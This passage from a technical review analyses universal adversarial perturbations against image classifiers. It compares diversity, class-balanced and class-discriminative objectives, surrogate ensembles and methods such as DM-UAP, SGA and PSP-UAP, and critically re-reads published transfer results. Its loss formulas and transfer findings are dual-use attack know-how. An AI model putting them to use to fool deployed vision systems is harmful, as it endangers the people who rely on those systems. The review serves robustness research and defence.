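−log( 1 − p_c(x + δ) ) − λ · d( p(x + δ), p(x + δ′) )

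where c is the network's label for the clean image, p is its list of class probabilities, δ and δ′ are two perturbations from the generator, and d is the cosine distance. The first term makes the attack succeed. The second rewards the generator when its two perturbations lead to different predictions for the same image.

Mopuri and colleagues wanted variety because repeated runs of the 2016 algorithm produced very similar perturbations. Park and colleagues noticed a similar lack of variety in targeted perturbations. They increased the variety by training a network on finer labels, with six sub-classes for each broad class, and targeting each sub-class separately. The perturbations for different kinds of bird then showed distinct patterns, so the variety available to an attacker may depend on how finely the surrogate divides its classes.

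On VGG-F, 257 labels accounted for 95% of the predictions under *NAG*, compared with 173 under the 2016 perturbation. If the predictions were spread evenly across all labels, the figure would be 950. In *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018) used the same kind of diversity term without any photographs. They trained the generator on "class impressions", images optimised from noise until the network confidently assigns them to a chosen class. With ten impressions per class, 212 labels accounted for 95% of the predictions.

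These counts don't show that any single perturbation is balanced, because both papers average the predictions over ten perturbations from the generator. If each of the ten sent every image to one class, and each had a different class, the average would show ten equally common labels even though each perturbation was as unbalanced as possible. The diversity term has the same limitation, because it only compares the effects of two perturbations on one image. A count is also an imprecise measure of dominance, since one label could cover 80% of the predictions while 172 others share another 15%.

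*NAG* also reports what happens to ResNet-50 when the weight λ changes:

| Weight on diversity | White-box fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.0% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.6% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.3% | 348 |

Raising the diversity term's weight from its lowest value to its highest adds 95 labels but lowers the fooling rate by almost 13 points. The first 62 labels account for only 2.4 points of that drop, and the last 33 account for more than ten. Weng and colleagues describe the term as a way to increase both the fooling rate and transfer, but these results show the opposite for the fooling rate on the surrogate.

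### A class-balanced objective

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Balanced Universal Perturbations for Adversarial Training*, try to spread the predicted labels across classes directly. They start from the premise that a dominant label makes the attack stronger on some classes than on others. Their diversity objective combines probability calibration with a penalty term, and accounts for the distribution of predicted labels across images and of probability within each image.

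A ten-class example shows why an objective might need both levels. Suppose a perturbed network gives "bird" a probability of 0.19 on every image and each of the other nine classes 0.09. The probabilities averaged over images have an entropy of 2.27, which is 98% of the maximum, so the attack would score as almost perfectly balanced under an objective based only on that average. But the predicted label is always "bird", so the entropy of the labels is zero.

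One simple way to prevent this is to maximise

H(p̄) − (1/n) Σᵢ H(pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the list of probabilities for image i and p̄ is the average over n images. (This is a standard quantity from information theory, given as an illustration and not as Ma and colleagues' formula.) The first term is large when the average is even, and the second is small when the network is confident about each image. In the "bird" example the two are equal, so the score is zero. It reaches its maximum of ln 10 only when the network makes confident predictions that are spread evenly over the classes.

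Such an objective needs large batches when there are many classes. If a batch has 64 images and the network is confident about each, the predictions can cover at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The entropy of the average prediction then can't exceed ln 64 = 4.16, whereas the maximum over all 1,000 classes is ln 1,000 = 6.91.

Ma and colleagues use the balanced perturbations mainly for defence. Ordinary adversarial training alternates between finding a perturbation that raises the network's loss and training the network to lower that loss. They replace this with a two-stage framework and argue that balanced perturbations expose the network to more varied attack directions. Their abstract reports that the balanced attack beats an ordinary universal attack on several benchmark datasets, and that training with it gives state-of-the-art clean accuracy and robustness to universal perturbations.

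The abstract doesn't mention unseen models, so the main results are evidence that class balance can strengthen an attack and make a network more robust, but not that it improves transfer. A white-box gain would be unsurprising on a dataset with few classes, because a dominant label limits the fooling rate.

### One perturbation for each class

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, measured how unevenly an ordinary universal perturbation affects different classes. They optimised one for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, at ε = 8/255, and found that accuracy fell for every class except "bird". Overall accuracy under attack was 20.9%, and bird images could account for about half of that. The accuracies don't show whether "bird" was also the most common prediction under attack, although this would explain why bird images were still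 classified correctly. On CIFAR-100, many classes also kept a high accuracy.

Benz and colleagues then optimised a separate perturbation for each class, which reduced accuracy on every CIFAR-10 class to around 10% or less. No class has to be spared, because each perturbation can push its class's images towards any other label. Fooling becomes nearly even across classes, but the attack is no longer practical, since the attacker would have to know an image's true class to choose the perturbation. Benz and colleagues acknowledge this and use the perturbations only to train a defence.

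The baseline method, from *Universal Adversarial Training*, updates the network and a single universal perturbation together at every step. In the class-wise version, each training image gets the current perturbation for its true class. One backward pass gives the gradients for both the network's weights and the perturbations. The training algorithm then changes the weights to lower the loss and the perturbations to raise it, and clips the perturbations to the budget.

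The table compares the two versions using accuracy, in percent, on clean images and under a universal perturbation. ImageNet-10 consists of ten randomly selected ImageNet classes.

| Dataset and network | Single, clean | Single, attacked | Class-wise, clean | Class-wise, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 93.7 | 88.5 | 93.6 | 93.0 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide-ResNet | 94.4 | 89.8 | 94.9 | 94.8 |
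| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 69.7 | 66.8 | 70.3 | 68.2 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide-ResNet | 76.0 | 71.8 | 77.1 | 74.0 |
| ImageNet-10, ResNet-18 | 89.8 | 80.2 | 89.2 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet-10, Wide-ResNet | 89.0 | 81.3 | 91.0 | 90.4 |

Class-wise training raises accuracy under attack in all six cases, by 4.5 to 9.1 points on the ten-class datasets and by 1.4 to 2.2 points on CIFAR-100. The gains on CIFAR-100 may be smaller because, with 100 classes, each perturbation is trained on far fewer images and a single dominant label spares a smaller part of the dataset. Clean accuracy stays about the same or improves. Adversarial training with image-specific perturbations also protected the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, giving 82.6% accuracy under attack, but cut its clean accuracy from 94.9% to 83.8%.

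The defence also evens out the classes to some extent. After training with a single perturbation, "bird", "cat", "deer" and "dog" remained the weakest classes under attack, and class-wise training raised accuracy on all four. "Bird" survives best on the undefended network but is among the most vulnerable classes on the defended one, so which classes are hard to fool depends on how the network was trained. Benz and colleagues didn't test transfer to other networks.

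### Attacking some classes and sparing others

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *CD-UAP*, deliberately make fooling uneven. The perturbation should change the labels of images from chosen classes and leave the rest alone, so that the attack is less conspicuous. (The paper calls the chosen classes "targeted", but they are the original classes of the images, not the class a targeted attack aims for.)

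Optimising an ordinary universal perturbation using only images of the chosen classes is not enough to make it specific to those classes. Zhang and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 with five classes and a ResNet-56. Accuracy fell by 63.2 points on those five classes, but also by 53.7 points on the other 95.

They therefore give the two groups separate losses and minimise

L = α · max(0, z_c − maxᵢ≠c zᵢ) on attacked classes, plus β · (−log p_c) on spared classes

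where c is again the network's label for the clean image. The first part is a margin loss with a floor at zero, so it ignores images whose label has already changed. The second part is the ordinary training loss, which protects the original label. When Zhang and colleagues used the plain logit or cross-entropy for the attacked classes, that part overpowered the protection and accuracy on the spared classes fell much further.

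The mix of training images matters here, because the two groups pull δ in different directions.

| Training images | Accuracy drop, attacked classes | Accuracy drop, spared classes |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked classes only | 63.2 | 53.7 |
| All classes, equal numbers | 8.0 | 1.8 |
| All classes, attack loss weighted 19 times | 48.2 | 19.4 |
| Half from each group | 48.8 | 17.3 |

A training set balanced over classes can be badly unbalanced for the attacker's goal. With equal numbers of images per class, only one image in 20 comes from an attacked class, and the protective loss dominates training. Drawing half of each batch from the attacked classes and half from the others corrects this.

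The best selective version does 14 points less damage to the five classes than an attack trained on them alone, and it still does 17 points of damage to the spared classes. The gap between attacked and spared classes was largest when the attack covered at most ten of the 100 classes or more than 90.

The bounded loss helps even when the attack covers all classes. On ImageNet at ε = 10/255, it gave higher white-box fooling rates than cross-entropy on VGG-19 (94.2% against 93.5%), ResNet-152 (90.2% against 86.8%) and Inception-v3 (85.9% against 83.1%). It shifts the optimization toward images whose predictions haven't yet changed, but it doesn't control which labels those images receive.

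Zhang and colleagues also measured transfer, using a perturbation aimed at three aircraft classes on ImageNet at ε = 15/255. They made it on VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and ResNet-152 in turn and tested each version on all four. Accuracy on aircraft fell by an average of 71 points on the surrogate, the network used to make the perturbation, and 29 points on the other networks, so about 40% of the intended effect transferred. Accuracy on the spared classes fell by an average of 17 points on the surrogate and 12 on the other networks, so nearly three quarters of the side effect transferred.

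The attack is optimised to spare certain classes on the surrogate, but nothing in the optimisation ensures that it spares them on another network. A class-balanced attack has the same problem, because labels that are evenly spread on the surrogate may be uneven on the target model. The aircraft results come from only 150 test images, so each image accounts for two thirds of a percentage point.

The paper concludes that perturbations transfer from ResNets to VGGs but not the other way round. Its table overstates this difference. Every row lists the surrogate's clean accuracy, even when a different network is tested, and the drops seem to be measured from that figure. If they are measured from the tested network's own clean accuracy instead, the drop for perturbations transferred from ResNet-152 to VGG-16 shrinks from 54.7 to 46.7 points, and the drop in the opposite direction grows from 0.7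 to 8.7. The difference is still large. The corrections cancel out, so the averages above don't change.

### Would balance improve transfer?

The main argument for balancing classes is that an attack otherwise wastes effort on the surrogate's dominant label. Once δ contains a feature that VGG-16 classifies as "brain coral", the optimiser can keep lowering the loss by strengthening that feature. If a target model classifies the feature differently, strengthening it helps the attacker only by making the target drop the original label. An objective that penalises a dominant label prevents the optimiser from relying on this feature and makes it look for other ways to lower the loss.

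Some of those other routes may be shared by more networks. An attack with even labels might push many images into neighbouring classes, such as cats into "dog", instead of pushing them all into one distant class. The same classes seem to be difficult for different networks. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared per-class accuracy across architectures and found cosine similarities above 0.93 on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. They suggest that a class has low accuracy when another class has very similar features, as with cats and dogs. If so, a perturbation that pushes images across such a boundary on one network might also do so on another. This evidence is indirect at best, because they compared accuracy on clean images, not the effects of universal perturbations.

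The published transfer results also give slight support for balance. The label counts for VGG-F can be compared with the fooling rates of perturbations made on that network, all at ε = 10/255.

| Method | Labels covering 95% of predictions | White-box fooling rate | Mean on five unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues | 173 | 93.7% | 50.4% |
| *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* | 212 | 92.4% | 54.2% |
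| *NAG* | 257 | 94.1% | 60.3% |

White-box success is nearly the same for all three, while transfer rises with the number of labels. The ranking is the same when results are averaged over six surrogates, with success rates of 52.3%, 56.1% and 62.6% on unseen networks. *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* transfers better than the 2016 method, even though its average white-box rate is about seven points lower.

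I wouldn't put much weight on this comparison, because the three methods differ in many ways. The two newer ones share a generator and a loss function that the 2016 algorithm lacks, and either could explain the improvement. The label counts also have the averaging problem described above.

Both generators did even better with several surrogates. The generator from *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* fooled three unseen networks on 68.5% of images when trained on three surrogates, compared with 61.5% for the best single surrogate. *NAG* reports 76.4% with four surrogates and 71.3% with VGG-16 alone, but its main results imply 64.4% for VGG-16 on the same three networks, which would make the gain 12 points instead of five. An ensemble therefore helps even when the loss already rewards diversity. Neither paper trained an ensemble without the diversity term, so their results don't show whether the term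 improves an ensemble.

The argument against balance is that the strong feature may be what transfers. The layer-by-layer measurements in the last section, including those in *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that the perturbation overwhelms the image in the surrogate's deep layers. It could do the same in a target model, even if that model associates the feature with a different class. Transfer would then depend on the strength of the feature rather than the surrogate's label for it.

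Balance would then work against the attacker. The pattern δ is the same for every image, so spreading the labels requires leaving the images some influence over the output. *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbation by Adversarial Example* instead optimises δ on images that already carry an image-specific perturbation, and adds a regulariser meant to make the universal perturbation more dominant.

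An attack can also avoid class features altogether. *TRM-UAP* (2023) needs no photographs and maximises the ratio of positive to negative activations in only the early layers of a network, on the view that low-level features are more generic. If networks resemble one another most in their early layers, an attack on those layers could transfer whether or not the wrong labels it produces are spread evenly over classes.

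The two arguments are partly compatible. A feature can be strong enough to erase the original label on many networks and still contain details that only help on the surrogate. A mild preference for balance might remove those details, but a strong one would weaken the feature itself. Weng and colleagues' non-target loss improved transfer by making surrogates agree about the classes other than the favoured one, but it doesn't require labels to be evenly distributed, so the result doesn't show whether balance improves transfer.

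The three ResNet-50 generators in *NAG* would be a direct test because they differ only in the weight on diversity, but Mopuri and colleagues give transfer results only for the middle weight. That generator fools ResNet-50 on 86.6% of images and six other networks on an average of 58.3%, a gap of 28 points. At the highest weight, the white-box rate is 76.3%, so that generator would transfer equally well only if its gap were 18 points, more than a third smaller. At the lowest weight, the white-box rate is only 2.4 points higher than at the middle weight, so that generator would transfer less well than the middle one if its gap were more than 2.4 points wider.

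## What fair comparisons need and what the published ones show

To find out whether combining models helps, an attacker could make one perturbation on several surrogates and another on the best single surrogate, using the same perturbation budget, training images, loss and computing time. Both would then be tested on a network that neither attack had used. Few published results on universal perturbations come close to meeting these conditions.

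Some experiments, such as Hayes and Danezis's ensemble test, don't include an unseen network. Mopuri and colleagues use unseen networks but report only the mean over three of them, so gains on two could hide a loss on the third. Each of the three also has a close relative in the ensemble (VGG-16 for VGG-19, ResNet-50 for ResNet-152, and VGG-F for CaffeNet). In X-Transfer, the larger pools also contain encoders more closely related to the targets. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* keeps computing time equal, but it tests image-specific attacks rather than universal ones. *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations* (2021) finds that an ensemble from one family transfers better than any single member, but its generator also computes a new perturbation for each image.

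The "best single surrogate" can also mean either the best one for each target or one chosen in advance. The best one for each target is a demanding baseline, because a black-box attacker can't find out which one that is. A surrogate chosen in advance could be a poor choice. A table that gives results for every surrogate-target pair allows both comparisons.

### A matched test with AlexNet and VGG-16

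Two papers have such tables, and both use the same pair of surrogates, AlexNet and VGG-16. The more recent one introduces DM-UAP, the 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues whose single-surrogate results appeared at the start of this report. DM-UAP makes the attacker's task harder during the optimisation by changing both the network and the images:

maximise over δ, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε:  (1/n) Σᵢ L( f_θᵢ*(xᵢ* + δ), yᵢ )

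Here yᵢ is the network's label for the clean image. The weights θᵢ* and the image xᵢ* minimise the loss without δ, within a distance ρ of the original weights and r of the original image. This makes the network as confident as possible in the label that δ has to change, which is why the method is called "maximin".

For each batch of images, DM-UAP takes ten small steps on the weights and then ten on the images, all of which lower the loss. It then updates δ to raise the loss and restores the original weights before the next batch. The limits on how far the weights and images can move grow over 20 passes through the data, so the task starts easy. In effect, the attack uses many slightly different copies of one network, which makes it a useful comparison for an ensemble of separate networks.

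Zhang and colleagues form the ensemble by averaging the losses of the two networks. The table shows fooling rates at ε = 10/255 on the three unseen networks for which they also report single-surrogate results.

| Images | Unseen network | AlexNet alone | VGG-16 alone | Both | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | GoogLeNet | 53.95 | 57.18 | 66.34 | +9.16 |
| 10,000 | VGG-19 | 63.03 | 94.12 | 91.33 | −2.79 |
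| 10,000 | ResNet-152 | 38.91 | 49.97 | 51.48 | +1.51 |
| 500 | GoogLeNet | 48.11 | 49.96 | 56.23 | +6.27 |
| 500 | VGG-19 | 58.38 | 89.03 | 82.74 | −6.29 |
| 500 | ResNet-152 | 33.92 | 43.57 | 42.62 | −0.95 |

The ensemble does clearly better on GoogLeNet, which is not closely related to any of the surrogates. It does worse on VGG-19, where VGG-16 alone works very well and adding AlexNet only reduces its influence. It makes little difference on ResNet-152. Averaged over the three networks, the ensemble gains 2.6 points with 10,000 images and loses 0.3 with 500.

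The paper's averages suggest a much larger benefit, at 76.88% for the ensemble and 69.81% for VGG-16 alone. But the ensemble's average covers six networks, two of them white-box, while the VGG-16 average covers five, one of them white-box. Over the five networks common to both tests, the gap widens to 9.7 points. AlexNet accounts for 8.4 of those points because it is a surrogate for the ensemble but unseen for the VGG-16 perturbation.

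A single surrogate from outside the pair sometimes does better than the ensemble. With 10,000 images, a perturbation made on GoogLeNet fools ResNet-152 on 57.29% of images, almost six percentage points more than the ensemble's perturbation does. With 500 images, some single network beats the ensemble on each of the three targets. An attacker who can choose from several networks may therefore gain more by replacing the surrogate than by adding AlexNet to it.

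The comparison between 10,000 and 500 images also changes the number of updates to δ. With the stated 20 passes and batches of 125, the larger set gives 1,600 updates and the smaller one 80, so part of the drop could come from stopping the optimisation too early.

### The same test with other methods

The other paper, *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023), introduces stochastic gradient aggregation (SGA), described below. Both papers also test SPGD, the basic attack that updates δ by the sign of each batch's gradient. Zhang and colleagues also test AT-UAP, which optimises δ on images that already carry their own perturbation.

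The next table shows how many percentage points the ensemble gains over the better of its two members, always with 10,000 images.

| Method | Results from | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPGD | Liu and colleagues | +18.5 | +1.6 | +3.6 |
| SGA | Liu and colleagues | +12.5 | −4.5 | +2.3 |
| SGA with momentum | Liu and colleagues | +11.1 | −4.2 | +3.4 |
| SPGD | Zhang and colleagues | −4.0 | +6.3 | −1.7 |
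| AT-UAP | Zhang and colleagues | +8.0 | +3.1 | +11.8 |
| SGA | Zhang and colleagues | +7.9 | −0.9 | +3.0 |
| DM-UAP | Zhang and colleagues | +9.2 | −2.8 | +1.5 |

All the SGA and DM-UAP rows show a clear gain on GoogLeNet, a small gain on ResNet-152 and a loss on VGG-19. The two SPGD rows are inconsistent. On GoogLeNet, the same attack with the same surrogates and budget gains 18.5 points in one paper and loses 4.0 points in the other.

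Most of this disagreement comes from how well each group's version of SPGD worked. The ensemble perturbation fools AlexNet, one of its own surrogates, on 93.77% of images in Liu and colleagues' experiment but on only 71.02% in Zhang and colleagues'. The batch sizes differ (250 and 125 images), and other settings may too. A weakly optimised ensemble attack can easily make the second model look useless. The effect is even clearer with 500 images, where Zhang and colleagues' SPGD ensemble fools its own surrogates on just 52% and 58% of images and loses 8 to 18 points on the unseen networks.

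The opposite problem affects AT-UAP, the only one of Zhang and colleagues' four methods in the table whose ensemble performs best on every target. Their single-surrogate results for AT-UAP are well below the originally published ones. From VGG-16 to GoogLeNet, for example, they report 42.39%, compared with 53.63% originally. Measured against the original figures, the ensemble gains only about three points on GoogLeNet and shows no gain on VGG-19 or ResNet-152.

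Whether DM-UAP outperforms SGA also depends on who measured SGA. DM-UAP's ensemble average of 76.88% is higher than the 73.89% that Zhang and colleagues measured for SGA with momentum, but lower than the 77.10% that Liu and colleagues reported for that attack on the same six networks.

Neither paper reports repeated runs or error ranges. With 50,000 test images, the choice of images adds an error of only about 0.2 points, but two runs of the same attack can differ by more than that. *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior* (Lee, Song and Son, 2025) gives a rough idea of this variation, based on five runs of its attack, PSP-UAP. For perturbations made on VGG-16, the standard deviation across runs was 0.33 points on VGG-19, 0.66 on GoogLeNet and 1.10 on ResNet-152.

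If DM-UAP varies as much, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6 points on those networks. The ensemble's gain on GoogLeNet and its loss on VGG-19 would then be far too large to be due to chance, but the 1.5-point difference on ResNet-152 could easily be. Differences between laboratories are larger than any of these.

### How much transfer one model can give

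Adding a second surrogate takes computing time that the attacker could instead use for a better optimisation with one surrogate. SGA improves optimisation with one surrogate by changing how the attack combines gradients from different images.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 0.70 for one batch and −0.01 for the next. An attack that steps by the sign of each gradient moves the pixel up and then down by the same amount, so the two steps cancel. If the attack adds the gradients first, it gets 0.69 and correctly moves the pixel up. Large batches would also smooth out such noise, but Liu and colleagues argue that large batches lead to sharp optima, which transfer poorly.

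SGA therefore takes trial steps with small batches. For VGG-16, it takes 250 images and makes 100 trial steps with ten images each, adding up the gradients. It then discards the trial perturbation and updates the original δ once, using the sign of the total. SVRE, described earlier, also discards the result of its inner loop, but it draws surrogates at random, while SGA draws images.

In SGA, each image contributes to about four gradients per update instead of one, so some of the benefit could come from extra computation. Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the trial perturbation itself while using the same number of gradients, and the attack did markedly worse. With the same cross-entropy loss, SGA's fooling rate was 4.9 to 6.5 points higher than SPGD's for each of five surrogates, averaged over the four networks not used as the surrogate.

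The table compares the gain from better optimisation with the gain from a second model. It uses Zhang and colleagues' results with 10,000 images, averaged over GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152.

| Method | VGG-16 alone | AlexNet and VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 57.0 | 60.8 |
| AT-UAP | 55.2 | 65.0 |
| SGA | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| DM-UAP | 67.1 | 69.7 |

Replacing SPGD with DM-UAP adds ten points without a second network, while including AlexNet in SPGD adds less than four. DM-UAP on VGG-16 alone reaches 60.9% with only 500 images, about the same as the SPGD ensemble with 10,000.

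Liu and colleagues' results favour the ensemble more. Adding AlexNet to SPGD gains 7.9 points and replacing SPGD with SGA gains 7.0, but doing both gains only 10.4. The two improvements partly overlap, as the earlier remedies for a dominant surrogate did.

These comparisons don't hold computing time equal. On VGG-16, SPGD takes 28 minutes, SGA 89 and DM-UAP 141. In the time DM-UAP needs for one network, SPGD could attack about five networks of that size, but neither paper tests such an ensemble. AlexNet is also a weak second model for two of the three targets. A DM-UAP perturbation trained on AlexNet alone does much worse than one trained on VGG-16 against VGG-19 and ResNet-152, though only about three points worse against GoogLeNet, so a stronger second model might add more.

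### An attack without photographs

PSP-UAP goes further and optimises the perturbation without photographs. A universal perturbation contains patterns from classes other than its dominant label. In an example from Lee and colleagues, DenseNet-121 classified a whole perturbation as "safe" but some crops of it as "brain coral", "puck" or "slot". The perturbation can therefore supply varied training images for its own optimisation.

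At each step, PSP-UAP adds random noise to the current δ, cuts out ten random regions and enlarges them to full size. It randomly rotates, rescales or shuffles each one, then updates δ to increase the activations in the network's convolutional layers. It also gives each sample a weight,

w = 1 / KL(P ‖ Q)

where P and Q are the network's predictions for the sample without and with δ. A small divergence means that δ hardly affects the sample, so that sample gets a large weight. This resembles min-max weighting, but it applies to training samples instead of surrogates and doesn't balance classes.

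The published loss has the form −log(w · A), where A is the size of a layer's activations. Since log(w · A) equals log w + log A, a fixed weight w would only add a constant, which doesn't affect the gradient. The ablation shows that reweighting helps on most networks, so the code presumably applies the weight outside the logarithm.

Lee and colleagues found that random transformations raised the fooling rate when applied to samples cut from the perturbation, but lowered it when applied to pure noise in two earlier data-free attacks. This suggests that transformations create useful variety only when the image contains patterns that the network can recognise.

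The next table compares PSP-UAP to SGA with momentum, which uses 10,000 photographs. It shows mean fooling rates on the four networks not used as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | SGA with momentum | PSP-UAP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 53.2 | 66.5 |
| VGG-16 | 62.0 | 70.5 |
| VGG-19 | 63.5 | 67.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 69.1 | 77.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 71.8 | 70.1 |

PSP-UAP transfers better than SGA from four of the five surrogates, although SGA has higher white-box rates on all five. The gain varies greatly by target. From VGG-16, PSP-UAP beats SGA by 25 points on ResNet-152, nine on GoogLeNet and just over one on AlexNet, but trails it by more than one on VGG-19.

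Lee and colleagues' PSP-UAP perturbation for VGG-16 also does better on ResNet-152 than the SGA and DM-UAP ensembles from both papers, at 74.1% against about 51% to 53%. On GoogLeNet, its 64.9% is within those ensembles' range of about 60% to 67%. An attack using one surrogate and no photographs thus seems to match or beat attacks using two surrogates and 10,000 photographs. But the SGA figures in Lee and colleagues' table are identical to those in the original paper, so this is a comparison between laboratories, and the SPGD results show how inaccurate such comparisons can be.

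The amount of tuning also matters. PSP-UAP uses a temperature to flatten the probabilities in the weight formula, and Lee and colleagues chose it separately for each surrogate. For VGG-16, using the same temperature as for every other surrogate lowers the fooling rate on GoogLeNet from 64.89% to 58.45%, although they call the effect of this choice minimal. The drop of more than six points is comparable to some of the ensemble gains in the earlier tables. They also tuned the transformations on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, so "data-free" describes only the optimisation of δ, not the design of the attack.

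### One protocol for six losses

Comparing methods under a common protocol removes many of these differences. Weng and colleagues' 2023 evaluation used 20,000 training images, five passes, batches of 20 and ε = 10/255 throughout. It varied only the loss, the surrogate, the image collection and the type of attack. Each attack used only one surrogate.

They compared six losses for untargeted attacks. Three appeared in earlier sections: cross-entropy, the margin loss, and the cosine loss, which makes the logits for the clean and perturbed images less similar. The other three are relative cross-entropy, which uses the difference between the clean and perturbed logits; the least-likely loss, which pushes each image towards the class the network ranks lowest; and the feature loss, which increases activations inside the network.

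The table shows mean fooling rates for perturbations optimised directly on ImageNet photographs. The four targets are DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, and the last column leaves out VGG-16.

| Loss | ResNet-50 surrogate, four targets | VGG-19 surrogate, four targets | VGG-19 surrogate, three targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 71.3 | 64.1 | 54.6 |
| Relative cross-entropy | 61.5 | 50.7 | 39.5 |
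| Cross-entropy | 59.9 | 52.8 | 41.2 |
| Least-likely class | 57.3 | 52.0 | 42.8 |
| Margin | 57.0 | 43.6 | 33.0 |
| Feature | 35.1 | 45.3 | 30.1 |

The cosine loss ranks first in every column, by about ten points or more, but the order of the other losses changes. Relative cross-entropy ranks second with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and fourth with VGG-19. With VGG-19, the feature loss has a higher average fooling rate than the margin loss across all four targets, but a lower one when VGG-16 is excluded. The feature-loss perturbation fools VGG-16, a close relative of the surrogate, on 90.8% of images and the other three networks on an average of 30%.

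Including a target from the same family as a surrogate also affects which surrogate looks best. With the cosine loss, perturbations made on ResNet-50 transfer better than those made on VGG-19 to DenseNet-121, GoogLeNet and ResNet-18, by 5 to 20 points. Those made on VGG-19 transfer better to VGG-16, by almost 12 points. A study with mostly VGG targets would therefore lead to a different choice of surrogate than one with mostly ResNet targets.

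Switching the training images from ImageNet to COCO lowers the margin loss's results by 12.8 points with ResNet-50 and 8.0 with VGG-19, so a comparison on COCO would make that loss look much weaker. The cosine loss's results change less, falling 2.5 points with ResNet-50 and rising 2.5 with VGG-19. Weng and colleagues conclude that the source of the training images hardly matters, which is true of the cosine loss but not of the margin loss.

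In targeted attacks, the margin loss is best at moving images to the chosen class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it succeeds on 11.8% of images, averaged over the unseen networks, compared with 8.6% for cross-entropy and 7.9% for the relative version. If any change of label counts as success, the rates are 47.7%, 48.0% and 46.5%, so the margin loss has no advantage by that measure.

The targeted margin attack from ResNet-50 seems to improve when COCO replaces ImageNet, rising from 11.8% to 13.6%. The whole improvement comes from GoogLeNet, where the rate rises from 2.6% to 8.5%, while it falls slightly on the other two networks. Weng and colleagues report no repeated runs or error ranges, so the change of photographs may have caused the improvement, or it may be one unusual result.

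In the other half of the evaluation, a trained generator computes a perturbation from each input image. Weng and colleagues count these attacks as universal because the same generator works for every image, but by the definitions used here they are image-specific. The ranking changes again, and with ResNet-50 ordinary cross-entropy comes first at 77.6%, while the feature loss rises from 35.1% to 73.7%. How methods rank on image-specific perturbations is therefore weak evidence of how they rank on universal ones, which is also a reason for caution with most ensemble research.

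### Budgets and targets

A larger perturbation budget can outweigh almost any difference in method. Lee and colleagues tested PSP-UAP and the earlier data-free attack TRM-UAP at three budgets. The table shows average fooling rates on unseen networks. ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, MobileNet-v3 and Inception-v3 each served as the surrogate for attacks on the other three.

| Budget | TRM-UAP | PSP-UAP | Difference |
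|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 36.1 | 43.4 | 7.3 |
| 10/255 | 45.0 | 56.1 | 11.1 |
| 16/255 | 67.7 | 81.7 | 14.0 |

At 16/255, the weaker attack scores almost 12 points higher than the stronger one at 10/255. PSP-UAP's lead nearly doubles between the smallest and the largest budget, so even when attacks are compared at equal budgets, the result can depend on which budget is used.

One result in these tests suggests that some attacks were poorly optimised. On MobileNet-v3 itself, TRM-UAP's fooling rate falls from 79.7% at 8/255 to 73.1% at 10/255. Any perturbation that fits the smaller budget also fits the larger one, so a good optimiser should do at least as well with the larger budget. Lee and colleagues chose TRM-UAP's settings for these networks themselves and report a standard deviation of only 0.96 points at 10/255, so the drop is more likely due to the settings than to chance.

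The choice of targets can matter more than the choice of surrogate. Lee and colleagues made perturbations on two newer networks, ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) and DeiT3 (a vision transformer). The ConvNeXt-B perturbation changed 59.5% of predictions on five older convolutional networks but only 13.9% on DeiT3. The DeiT3 perturbation changed 43.1% of predictions on the older networks but only 9.5% on DeiT3, its own surrogate.

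Zhang and colleagues also used transformers as surrogates to attack older convolutional networks. With ViT-B as the surrogate, DM-UAP reached an average of 54.6%, compared with 40.5% for SPGD, so better optimisation also helps when an attack transfers from a transformer to convolutional networks. The ensemble tests with AlexNet and VGG-16 included no transformer targets. Their gains on GoogLeNet show that adding a second model can help against an unseen convolutional network, but not whether the same pair would do better than VGG-16 alone against a transformer.
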